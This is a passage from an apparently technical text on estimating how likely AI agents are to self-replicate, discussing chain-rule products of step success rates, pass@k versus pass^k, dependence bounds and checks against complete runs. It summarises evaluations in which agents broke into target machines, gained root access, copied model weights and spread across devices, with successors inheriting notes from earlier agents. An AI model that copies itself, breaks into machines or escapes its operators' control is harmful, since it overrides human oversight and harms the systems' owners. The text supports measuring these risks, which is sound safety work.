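This happened at the second hop of Palisade's experiment. Of 114 runs, 108 obtained a username and password, 90 logged in with them, and 107 got root access. Logging in was unnecessary because a flaw in the target let the agent run commands through the web application. Air and colleagues note in their table that dividing 107 by 90 gives a "success rate" of 119%. If they had tested the steps separately and assumed that login was required, their estimate of the probability of root access could not have exceeded 90/114, or 79%. The actual rate was 94%. A separate test of getting root after a login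 would not have revealed the mistake in the list of steps, because its success rate could not exceed 100%.

GPT-5.1's results contain a smaller anomaly of the same sort, with 78 runs finding the model files although only 77 got root access. The files were on the agent's own machine, so it could look for them before breaking in. If both steps are necessary, doing them in a different order doesn't change the probability of completing both, but the second rate then no longer measures success after the first step.

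Some of Palisade's agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying them from the first machine, although the prompt hadn't suggested it. A tester who had defined the step as copying files from one machine to the other would have marked those runs as failures. It is safer to define a step by its result, in this case that the weights are on the target. A second route can then raise the step's success rate, and the rates of the steps can still be multiplied. If the invented agent tried a download whenever copying failed, and this worked half of the time, the rate for that step would rise from 0.7 to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the probability of replication from 16.8% to 20.4%. This route exists only for models whose weights are public.

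Omitting a step can only raise the estimate, because each step multiplies it by at most 1. Adding a missing step that the agent passes 90% of the time lowers the estimate from 16.8% to 15.1%, and adding one that it passes 10% of the time lowers it to 1.7%. Palisade's targets lacked defences such as firewalls and intrusion detection, and they kept login details for the whole machine where a successful attacker could read them. Air and colleagues say that real web applications rarely expose such details, so an attacker would usually need several more steps to get from the application to the operating system.

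Steps are especially easy to overlook in the gaps between two tests. Suppose that Palisade had tested breaking in and copying separately, and that the researchers had started the copying agent themselves each time. The break-in succeeded in 30 of 47 runs, and 9 of the 15 copying agents that got started produced a working copy. The product would have been

30/47 × 9/15 = 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.38,

twice the real success rate of 19%. Both tests would have been sound, and together they would have missed the most common failure in the whole chain. (The calculation assumes that the copying agents would have done equally well in the 15 runs that never launched one.)

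A list can have both faults at once, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. For a safety assessment, missing a route is the more dangerous mistake because it makes an agent look less capable than it is. Running the whole task a few times can help catch this mistake even if every run fails, because a run that reaches a late step without passing an earlier one shows that the earlier step wasn't necessary.

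### A test of the milestone method from 2024

Højmark and colleagues measured how much such problems matter by applying the milestone method to ten tasks that were easy enough to run in full. The tasks, several adapted from the GAIA benchmark for AI assistants, required an agent to run Python code, work in a terminal and solve logic and arithmetic problems. The researchers chose tasks with a strongly sequential structure, which favours the method. Agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 attempted each task 100 times from beginning to end and each milestone 100 times from saved successes. In every condition, the researchers instructed the agent to submit its intermediate results.

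The researchers then graded the complete runs in two ways. The strict grading required the agent to submit every intermediate result correctly and in the right order, while the other counted only the final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Estimate from milestones | Complete runs, all results required | Complete runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
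| Debugging program | 2 | 0.364 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 0.176 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 0.666 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 0.317 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 0.392 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Food sales | 2 | 0.769 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 0.248 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Freon volume | 2 | 0.556 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Double then double | 8 | 0.952 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

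With strict grading, the estimates were close to the success rates of the complete runs, averaging 44% across the ten tasks compared with 46%. Only the agent script's true rate fell outside the 97.5% interval around its estimate, and that rate was itself measured from one success in 100 runs. The chain rule's arithmetic therefore works on real agents when its conditions hold.

When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten true rates were above the intervals and none were below. The rates for the marathon and Collatz tasks were above by less than two percentage points, a difference too small to confirm with 100 runs. The difference is much clearer for the freon task, which is to calculate the volume of a refrigerant. The success rate estimated from the milestones was 56%, but the agent gave the right final answer in 91% of runs. In 33 of its 100 runs, the answer was correct although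 an intermediate result was wrong, missing or out of order. The scavenger hunt had a gap of the same size. Højmark and colleagues conclude that prescribing a sequence of checkpoints excludes many valid solutions, and they expect the problem to grow as tasks become more complex.

How far this applies to replication depends on the steps. An agent can reach a correct sum without reporting the subtotal, but it can't replicate without model weights and a machine to run them on. It can meet those requirements in many ways, however, and a list of specific actions would exclude some of those ways. The good agreement under strict grading supports only the version of the method that starts from the agent's own successes, because none of the estimates in the table came from hand-made states.

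### Using the product as a prediction

Later work treats the product less as a substitute for complete runs and more as a forecast to compare them with. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose that evaluators calculate the expected success rate from separate steps before they run the whole task, and then report the logarithm of the ratio between the two, which they call the "horizon residual":

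Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed).

A Γ near zero means that the success rates on the steps explain the success rate on the whole task. If Γ is positive, complete runs succeed less often than the step rates predict. If it is negative, they succeed more often, perhaps because the agent recovers from mistakes or finds a route that isn't on the list. In the example of Palisade's omitted handover, the expected rate is 38% and the observed rate is 19%, so Γ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

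If evaluators record how far each complete run got, they can split the residual into one term per step. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the step's separately tested success rate to its success rate in complete runs. For Palisade, the whole 0.69 would appear at the launch of the copying agent, which succeeded half the time in complete runs but which a separate test implicitly scores as 100%. Peng and colleagues caution that such a term shows the step where the shortfall appears, which may not be where it began. For example, a disk that is too small might cause no trouble until the weights are copied to it.

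Peng and colleagues propose multiplying only when the agent follows a single path on which every step is necessary and each starting point could have resulted from the one before. If a tester builds clean starting points one by one, they may belong to different solutions. For instance, an agent might install one program for running models, then start the next step on a machine prepared with a different one. When the agent can choose between routes or go back after a failure, they recommend simulating the possible transitions between states instead.

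When a test covers several environments, the success rates are multiplied within each environment and the products are then averaged. If an agent passes each of two steps 90% of the time with one cloud provider and 10% with another, its average probability of passing both is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 41%. Multiplying the two average rates would instead give 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

Another line of work avoids a fixed list of steps. Højmark and colleagues had suggested that evaluators borrow from the statistics of rare events, and two papers have since applied such methods to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives each sample a numerical score for how close it comes to the rare event. The algorithm sets a threshold that a fair share of samples exceed, discards the rest, makes varied copies of the remaining samples, and repeats this with a higher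 threshold until the samples reach the event. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that passed each threshold. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a closely related method, subset simulation. A sample can't exceed a high threshold without exceeding the lower ones, so it can't skip a step.

To use this for replication, an evaluator would need a score that rises with every kind of progress, including kinds nobody has thought of. They would also need many varied continuations of each promising run, which could take a long time, since a single replication in Palisade's experiment took 30 to 60 minutes.

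## Single-attempt rates and pass@k

Every rate in the products so far has been a single-attempt rate, the probability that one attempt succeeds. Many evaluations instead report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@1 is the single-attempt rate, but pass@k rises quickly above that rate as k grows. An agent that passes a step half the time has a pass@2 of 75% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. Using the 99.9% in a chain of steps where the 50% belongs greatly overestimates the probability of replication.

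### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k comes from research on models that write code, where a program that fails its tests does no harm and the user can generate another. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) supplied the estimator that later agent studies have adopted.

The simplest method is to make k attempts at each task and record whether any succeeded, but the result then depends heavily on chance. Chen and colleagues made n = 200 attempts per task, counted the successes c, and calculated

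pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those selections that contain only failures. Suppose that an agent succeeds once in ten attempts and the evaluator wants to know its pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and C(9, 5) = 126 of them miss the success, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.50.

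Putting the observed rate of 0.1 straight into the first formula gives 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. An agent whose true rate is 0.1 does have a pass@5 of 0.41, but it doesn't always succeed exactly once in ten attempts. In 35% of batches it never succeeds, and both methods then give zero. Averaged over all possible results of ten attempts, the shortcut gives 0.35 and the estimator gives the correct 0.41. The estimator's higher value for one success, 0.50, makes up for the batches with none.

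### Success on every attempt

People who rely on an agent usually care about the probability that all k attempts succeed, rather than that at least one does. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) named this measure pass^k (read "pass hat k") in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. For a single task it equals pᵏ, and its estimator is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% success rate, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The tasks must therefore have varied widely in difficulty, and the agent must have solved some of them almost every time.

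The formula for pass^k has the same form as a product over the steps of replication, but it applies to repeated attempts at one task rather than single attempts at different tasks. If an agent has the same success rate on each of four steps, its probability of passing all of them equals its pass^4 on any one of them. However, a high pass^4 for obtaining a machine doesn't measure how well the agent can copy the weights.

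### Multiplying pass@10 scores

The invented evaluation, with success rates of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, shows how much the choice of score matters. The table assumes that these rates are exact and that all attempts are independent.

| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One complete run succeeds | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 16.8% |
| At least one of ten complete runs succeeds | 1 − (1 − 0.168)¹⁰ | 84% |
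| Every step succeeds at least once in ten attempts of its own | (1 − 0.2¹⁰) × (1 − 0.3¹⁰) × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) × (1 − 0.4¹⁰) | 99.9% |

The 99.9% is the product of the four pass@10 scores. It is the probability that every component task succeeds at least once in its own ten attempts, which few evaluators want to know. To get the pass@10 of the whole task, an evaluator has to multiply the single-attempt rates first and then apply the formula for repeated attempts to the product, which gives 84%.

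*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that, for two independent parts and more than one attempt, the product of the parts' pass@k scores is always higher than the pass@k of the whole task. If an agent solves each part half of the time and has two attempts, each part has a pass@2 of 0.75, and the product is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. A single run solves both parts with probability 0.25, so at least one of two runs does so with probability 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375. The difference of 0.125 is the probability that one run solves only the first part and the other only the second, which the product counts as a success even though neither run finished the task.

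The error is far larger for weaker agents. The agent in the earlier example completes one run in a thousand, passing each of four equally hard steps 18% of the time. Its pass@10 is 86% on every step. The product of the four scores is 54%, but the agent's actual chance of at least one success in ten complete runs is 1%.

### What the product takes for granted

The 99.9% is the probability that the invented agent replicates only if the agent gets up to ten tries at every step, or up to 40 in all. The agent would also have to know which try had worked and keep that result while working on the next step.

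It is easy to tell whether a login worked, but harder to tell whether a rented machine will be adequate or whether a copy will still be running tomorrow. In a test, the evaluator's software makes these judgements. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that knows the tests. In their results, most of the benefit of 100 samples depended on having the tests. Their strongest model wrote at least one correct program in 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. When they instead submitted the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, compared with 37.7% when it generated only one sample.

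Agents also often end failed attempts as if they had finished the task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, examined almost 80,000 failed attempts at business tasks such as refunds and booking changes. In 85% of them, the agent ended the conversation with its completion marker and no open question. An agent that mistakes a failure for a success won't use its remaining tries.

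Keeping progress is a separate problem, because evaluators normally reset the environment after every attempt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the estimators for pass@k and pass^k are valid only if earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. Real failures can lock an account, use up money or alert a defender. Multiplying pass@10 scores is therefore valid only if failed attempts have no lasting effects and the results of successful ones persist. An agent that can retry steps within a run may come close to meeting these conditions on some steps, but its chance of replicating then depends on the consequences of each failure.

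### Turning a published score into a single-attempt rate

This matters for RepliBench because the result that others quote from it is a pass@10 score. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, exceeded 50% pass@10 on 15 of the 20 task families. For a single task, solving the first formula for p gives the single-attempt rate:

p = 1 − (1 − pass@k)^(1/k) = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) = 0.067.

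An agent with a pass@10 of 50% thus succeeds in about 6.7% of its individual attempts. If replication took four steps of this kind, a complete run would succeed with probability 0.067⁴, or about one in 50,000, and the chance of at least one success in ten complete runs would be about one in 5,000. Multiplying the four 50% scores would instead give 6%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other scores, always for four equally hard steps and independent attempts.

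| Pass@10 on each step | Single-attempt rate on each step | Product of the four pass@10 scores | At least one success in ten complete runs | Success in one complete run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7% | 6% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 80% | 15% | 41% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 21% | 66% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 37% | 96% | 17% | 1.9% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 99.6% | 47% | 6% |

Even an agent that almost never fails ten times in a row at any step can fail most of its complete runs.

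Palisade's percentages are success rates per complete run, so they look low beside RepliBench's, even though a complete run is harder than a single component. Claude Opus 4 made two working copies in 36 runs, a success rate of 6%. The estimator converts this into a pass@10 of 1 − C(34, 10) / C(36, 10) = 48%. Opus 4's pass@10 for the whole sequence from break-in to working copy is therefore close to the 50% threshold for a single component.

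News reports often omit the number of attempts. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes AISI's figure of over 60% as a success rate, without saying how many attempts it covers. The earlier result of 13% for four such steps is correct only if the 60% is a single-attempt rate. If 60% were the pass@10 for each step, the single-attempt rate would be 8.8%, and a complete run would succeed about once in 17,000 tries.

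The conversion also requires the score for a single task. If a RepliBench family's score is an average over its tasks, 50% could mean that the agent has a pass@10 of 50% on every task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. The average single-attempt rate would be 6.7% in the first case and 50% in the second, and other combinations of task scores could put it anywhere in between.

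A smaller complication is that testers may tune an agent to do well over many attempts. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models had its best pass@1 at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how much its outputs vary, and its best pass@100 at a much higher one. Raising the temperature can make each attempt less likely to succeed while making it more likely that at least one of many attempts does. A single-attempt rate calculated from the score of an agent tuned this way will be lower than the agent could achieve if tuned for one attempt.

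### How far apart the scores are for real agents

Li and colleagues gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance and internal support, resetting the records each time. The table shows six of their 18 models. The last column shows the single-attempt rate that results from wrongly applying the conversion to the benchmark's average pass@20.

| Agent's model | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 20 | Tasks solved all 20 times | Rate inferred from pass@20 |
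|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 6.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% | 10.6% |
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 61.5% | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 29.2% | 0% | 1.7% |

For Claude Opus 5, the inferred rate is about a ninth of the real one. The conversion assumes that the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task, but Opus 5 solved 241 tasks on every attempt and never solved another 106.

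GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same single-attempt rate, but their other scores are very different. Astra was consistent, always solving 231 tasks and never solving 147. Kimi-K3 always solved only 68 and never solved only 31. Its results on most tasks varied between attempts, so extra attempts help it much more. Neither agent's pass@20 could be predicted from its average success rate.

Using pass@20 in a chain of tasks could even rank the less capable agent higher. If a job consists of four tasks drawn independently at random from this benchmark, and all four must succeed at the first attempt, Opus 5 would complete it 0.665⁴ = 20% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B 0.517⁴ = 7% of the time. Raising their pass@20 scores to the fourth power instead gives 39% and 64%, which would make Qwen look more capable.

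The column for tasks solved all 20 times comes from Li and colleagues' counts. Their own pass^20 figures are somewhat higher for most models (17.6% for Kimi-K3, for instance) because they use the shortcut (c/n)²⁰. This gives a task solved 19 times out of 20 a score of 36% instead of zero. They acknowledge that the shortcut is biased, upwards in this case, but prefer it because the unbiased estimator gives zero to any task with fewer than k successes and so can't distinguish between weak agents.

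With fewer attempts the gap is smaller but still substantial. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 54% and a pass^3 of 31% on one group of 48 tasks, so it solved 26 tasks at least once and 15 every time. The other 11 of those 26 had one or two successes each, so the single-attempt rate must lie between 39% and 47%. Readers can calculate such a range whenever a study publishes both measures from the same three attempts, but the range widens quickly with more attempts.

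### Which score to use

Pass@k is a good measure of whether an agent has an ability at all. In *ReplicationBench*, which tests whether agents can reproduce astrophysics papers, not whether they can replicate themselves, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22% but reached 39% when they counted only its best attempts. They conclude that models can do many of the tasks but struggle to do them reliably. In a safety assessment, a best-attempt score is a useful warning if the agent could try again. The choice of k should reflect how many tries the agent would realistically have and whether a failure would prevent further tries.

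Other evaluators have good reason to avoid pass@k. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents three times on each of 50 structural-engineering jobs but did not report pass@3, because it would reward retrying and the intended deployment allows only one attempt. The agents succeeded in 82.9% of attempts and passed 67.3% of the jobs all three times. The weakest agent, running on MiniMax-M3, succeeded in 50% of attempts and passed 18% of the jobs all three times.

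A complete run resembles a deployment in which the agent gets one attempt at each step, so the step scores multiplied together should be single-attempt rates. If evaluators publish the number of attempts and successes for each task, readers can calculate both single-attempt rates and pass@k. A pass@k score alone can hide large differences in single-attempt rates. With 20 attempts at a step, the unbiased estimator gives a pass@10 of 100% whenever the agent succeeded at least 11 times. If four steps all have perfect pass@10 scores, the estimated chance of completing a run could therefore be anywhere from about 9% (0.55⁴) to 100%.

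## When success on one step predicts success on another

Evaluators who multiply scores from separate step tests make two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The first is that the steps are independent, which means that if a tester helped failed runs past a step, they would do as well on the next one as runs that passed. The second is that success rates from prepared states equal the conditional rates in complete runs, so an agent that a tester places at a step passes it as often as an agent that got there by itself. The chain rule requires accurate conditional rates but not independence.

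Either assumption can hold without the other. Suppose that some networks are easy for the agent at every stage and others are hard. When the agent obtains a machine, it is usually on an easy network and will probably copy the weights too, so the steps aren't independent. Multiplying the success rates still gives the right probability if testers start the copying test on machines that the agent obtained in earlier runs, because most of those are also on easy networks. Now suppose that every machine the agent can reach has the same slow connection, and that the agent succeeds in copying the weights over it half the time. The steps are independent, but testers who supply a faster machine will measure a copying success rate of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

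Independence between steps matters when testers average each step's success rate over all the environments an agent may meet, rather than only over those where it has passed the earlier steps.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

Suppose that the four invented rates, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, are correct averages over all environments. Imagine 100 runs in which a tester helps the agent past every failure, so that each run has a result for all four steps. Then 80 runs pass the first step, 70 the second, 50 the third and 60 the fourth, and only runs that pass all four would have finished without help. At most 50 runs can pass all four, since only 50 pass the third. There may also be none, because the 20 + 30 + 50 + 40 = 140 failures could be spread so that every run has at least one. The probability of replication can therefore be anything from 0 to 50%, and would be 16.8% if the steps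 were independent.

For n steps with average rates P₁ to Pₙ, the limits (known as the Fréchet bounds) are

max(0, P₁ + … + Pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n steps) ≤ min(P₁, …, Pₙ).

In the running example, the four rates add up to 2.6. Subtracting 3 gives −0.4, so the lower limit is zero. The next table shows the limits for four steps with equal rates.

| Rate on each of four steps | Lowest possible | Product | Highest possible |
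|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 96.1% | 99% |
| 95% | 80% | 81.5% | 95% |
| 80% | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 6.3% | 50% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.01% | 10% |

If the agent is very reliable at every step, the product of its success rates is close to the lower limit on the true probability, so dependence between steps can raise that probability but hardly reduce it. If the agent is weak, the true probability can be a thousand times the product. Very low products look the most reassuring in a safety assessment, but they rely most heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent.

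Reliability engineers have faced the same problem. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Bishop and Povyakalo on software that fails only when all of its components fail. If those failures can depend on each other in any way, separate tests of the components support no stronger claim than the same amount of testing on the whole system. Similarly, an agent replicates itself only when it succeeds at every step, so an evaluator who can't rule out dependence between steps can't support a stronger claim by multiplying their success rates.

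The limits depend on each rate being correct for the situations the agent will face. If the prepared states are easier than the real ones, the true probability can be below the lower limit.

### Causes that several steps share

In the example with two cloud providers, the agent passed both steps 41% of the time, while the product of its average rates was 25%. The gap widens as the number of steps grows. Suppose that half of all environments give the agent a success rate of 0.9 at each of four steps, and the other half give it 0.1. Its average rate at every step is 0.5, and 0.5⁴ is 6%. The actual probability of passing all four is

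(0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) / 2 = (0.6561 + 0.0001) / 2 = 33%.

With eight such steps, the product would be 0.4% and the true probability 22%.

Half of all runs start in a favourable environment, but 90% of the runs that pass the first step are in one, because most runs elsewhere have failed by then. The success rate at the second step is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 among the runs that reach it. Nearly all the runs that pass two steps are in favourable environments, so the rate rises to 0.89 at the third step and 0.90 at the fourth. With these conditional rates, the chain rule gives the correct overall probability, 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 = 0.33. Testers who start each step in a freshly chosen environment instead measure a success rate of 0.5 at every step. The mix of easy and hard tasks on τ-bench similarly raised GPT-4o's pass^8 above the eighth power of its average success rate.

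Testers can also create a shared cause by accident, for instance through refusals. In Palisade's experiment, GPT-5.4 went ahead with the task in 44% of its runs. If an agent decides once per run whether to go ahead, the estimate should include that factor of 0.44 only once. But if testers split the task into four steps with separate prompts, get the same share of refusals at each, and count refusals as failures, the product will include the factor four times. Refusals would then reduce the estimate to about 4% of what it would be without them, rather than 44%. Testers can avoid this by leaving refusals out of the step rates and multiplying by 0.44 once at the end.

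A shared cause can also make the product too high, if it helps the agent at one step and hinders it at another. Cheap household devices are often easy to break into but poor at running language models, while servers with powerful graphics processors are usually better guarded. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an account of Anthropic's study published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, which is extremely slow for an agent that has to write and run commands.

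Suppose that on half of all targets, an agent has a 90% chance of breaking in and a 10% chance of running the model, and on the other half these chances are reversed. Both steps average 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. But on every target, the agent's chance of passing both steps is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%.

### A condition on every history

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme example of a shared cause, in which chance decides at the start of a campaign whether all its attempts will succeed, with probability r, or all will fail. A network that either blocks or permits all outgoing traffic could have roughly this effect. Testers who begin a new campaign for every attempt will measure a success rate of r at each of two steps. Multiplying these rates gives r², but an agent that keeps its progress and has two attempts in the same campaign passes both steps with probability r. If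 r is 0.1, the product is 1% and the true probability is 10%.

The transport assumption is that the measured rate is at least as high as the agent's chance of success in deployment. It must therefore hold after every possible history, not just on average. A history includes the agent's memory, the state of its harness and the results of any random choices so far. In the example, an agent that has passed the first step is certain to pass the second, so its chance there is 1, but the measured rate is r.

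The condition is sufficient for a single run because, by the chain rule, the true probability is the product of the conditional rates. Each conditional rate is an average over histories in which the agent passed all the earlier steps. If the agent's chance of passing the next step is no higher than the measured rate after any of these histories, the conditional rate is no higher either. The product of the measured rates is therefore at least as high as the true probability.

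In the mixed environments, the average rate of 0.5 fails this condition because an agent in a favourable environment has a 90% chance of success at every step. Using 0.9 throughout gives a valid upper limit of 0.9⁴ = 66%, twice the true probability of 33%. An evaluator who knows how often each environment occurs can calculate the exact figure instead.

The condition rules out only dependence that raises the agent's chance on a later step above the measured rate. If earlier mistakes or a spent budget make a later step harder, the agent's chance on that step falls below the measured rate, and the product of the rates is still an upper limit. But the product then overestimates how often the agent replicates.

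### When earlier steps make later ones harder

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how language models' accuracy changes over a long task. The researchers made the task very simple so that lack of knowledge or poor planning couldn't explain the failures. The prompt contained a dictionary of common words, each with a number. At every turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

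All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If accuracy stays constant at p per turn, the share of flawless runs falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p turns. At 99% accuracy, that is 69 turns, so someone who tested only the first turn would have expected the model to go much longer without a mistake.

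To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers in the conversation with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when all the inserted answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call "self-conditioning". They suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed well after a long, correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

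Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. Self-conditioning may therefore be a smaller problem for agents that run on current reasoning models, though adding numbers is a much narrower task than installing a model on an unfamiliar machine. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that similar behaviour had contributed to roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They acknowledge that judging which steps in such runs were correct is subjective.

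These results don't translate directly into lower conditional rates for replication, because a wrong total is a failed step and the chain rule excludes runs that have failed a step. But an agent may need a dozen failed commands before it gets into a machine, and those commands remain in its context when it starts to copy the weights. An agent tested from a prepared state usually starts without them. Showing the models only their most recent turns improved accuracy in the adding task, which suggests that starting a fresh agent for each stage of replication may help. Palisade's harness did something similar with the open-weight models, although the handover often failed.

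Long runs can also use up a limited resource. Palisade's agents sometimes ran out of context, and a step test that begins with an empty context will rarely reveal this. A time limit on the whole run has the same effect. Suppose an agent is equally likely to take 10 or 30 minutes on each of four steps. If each step test allows 30 minutes, the agent always succeeds, and the product of its success rates is 100%. If a complete run is limited to 80 minutes, the agent finishes only when at most two steps are slow. This happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations of fast and slow steps, so the agent completes 69% of its runs.

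The lower and upper Fréchet bounds for this agent are both 100%. They fail because the agent had 120 minutes in total across the step tests but only 80 in the complete run. To prevent this, testers can record how much time and context the agent has left each time it passes a step in a complete run, then start the test of the following step with amounts drawn from those records.

### Anthropic's test on household devices

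Small models in Zhou and Freeman's study could have made mistakes when combining steps only because the success rates of the individual steps multiply, or they could be worse at a step when they reach it by themselves. Some of the study's figures help show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart.

According to 华尔街见闻, the difficult step for an automated replicator is getting a model to run on hardware it has never seen, where drivers and software packages often conflict. The agent that succeeded on eight of nine hardware types ran on Qwen3.5-9B and had to install another model, Llama3.1-8B, on machines that included a Mac, a PC with a gaming graphics card and a small Jetson Nano board. When an agent on the same model faced unfamiliar household hardware without help from earlier agents, it succeeded 45% of the time. A figure like this 45% is the right one to use when multiplying step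 rates, not the share of hardware types on which an agent succeeded.

For the end-to-end test, the researchers set up an isolated network of eight cloud machines running an emulated version of Android and put the first agent on one of them. The agents had to find neighbouring machines through a debugging connection left open, transfer the weights and harness, get Llama3.1-8B running, check that it worked, and launch the next generation. GLM-5.2 took over all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Like Claude in Palisade's experiment, it installed a model other than itself.

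Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the study to complete this test.

Multiplication alone could explain such a result. Suppose that Qwen3.5-9B passes the setup step 45% of the time and each of three other steps 90% of the time (the 90% is invented). It would then make a copy in 0.45 × 0.9³ = 33% of single attempts. If a trial required three successes in a row, the agent would pass 3.5% of trials and have an 84% chance of failing all five, even if it did as well at every step as in the separate tests. To show that combining the steps makes each of them harder, researchers would need the agent's success rate at setup in complete runs. A rate near 45% would support the multiplication explanation, while a rate of 20% would mean that something earlier in the run was hindering the agent.

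Records from earlier agents can also improve an agent's chances. In another part of the study, 华尔街见闻 reports, a harness called Memento replaced stuck agents and gave their successors the error logs, debugging notes and list of strategies from earlier agents. Over six generations of agents running Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, although Qwen3.5-9B's weights stayed the same. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no difference, apparently because the small model couldn't identify which questions to send.

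The notes violate the condition that the upper limit hold for every history. An evaluator who tests agents without notes and treats 45% as an upper limit for the setup step will underestimate later generations' success rate by a factor of up to 1.9 at that step alone. Tests need to give the agent whatever memory it would have in deployment, and an upper limit needs to be measured with the most helpful notes an agent could plausibly inherit.

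### Checking the product against complete runs

The most direct check is to run the whole task repeatedly and compare the success rate with the product. Suppose the testers in the running example add 20 complete runs and 4 succeed. The observed rate of 20% is close to the predicted 16.8%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of success probabilities reasonably compatible with 4 successes in 20, extends from about 8% to 42%. The true rate could be half the product or twice it. Peng and colleagues' residual is ln(0.168 / 0.20) = −0.17 here, but given that interval it could be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.7.

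Even if the product of the step success rates were known exactly, the testers would need roughly 130 complete runs for an 80% chance of detecting that the agent succeeds half as often as the product implies, and about 45 to detect that it succeeds twice as often. Lower success rates require more runs.

The testers can learn more from the same runs by recording how far each one got. In the running example, suppose that the agent obtained a machine in 16 of the 20 complete runs, copied the weights in 8, started the model in 5 and kept it running in 4.

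| Step | Rate from prepared states | Rate among complete runs that reached the step |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a machine | 16/20 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Copy the weights | 14/20 = 70% | 8/16 = 50% |
| Start the model | 10/20 = 50% | 5/8 = 63% |
| Keep it running | 12/20 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% |

The overall success rates are similar, but the agent did worse at copying in the complete runs and better at the next two steps, so two opposite errors may be cancelling out. For example, the agent's machines may have slower connections than the testers' machine, while the machines on which copying succeeds may be unusually good. Chance could also explain all of these differences, since the last two rates come from eight and five runs.

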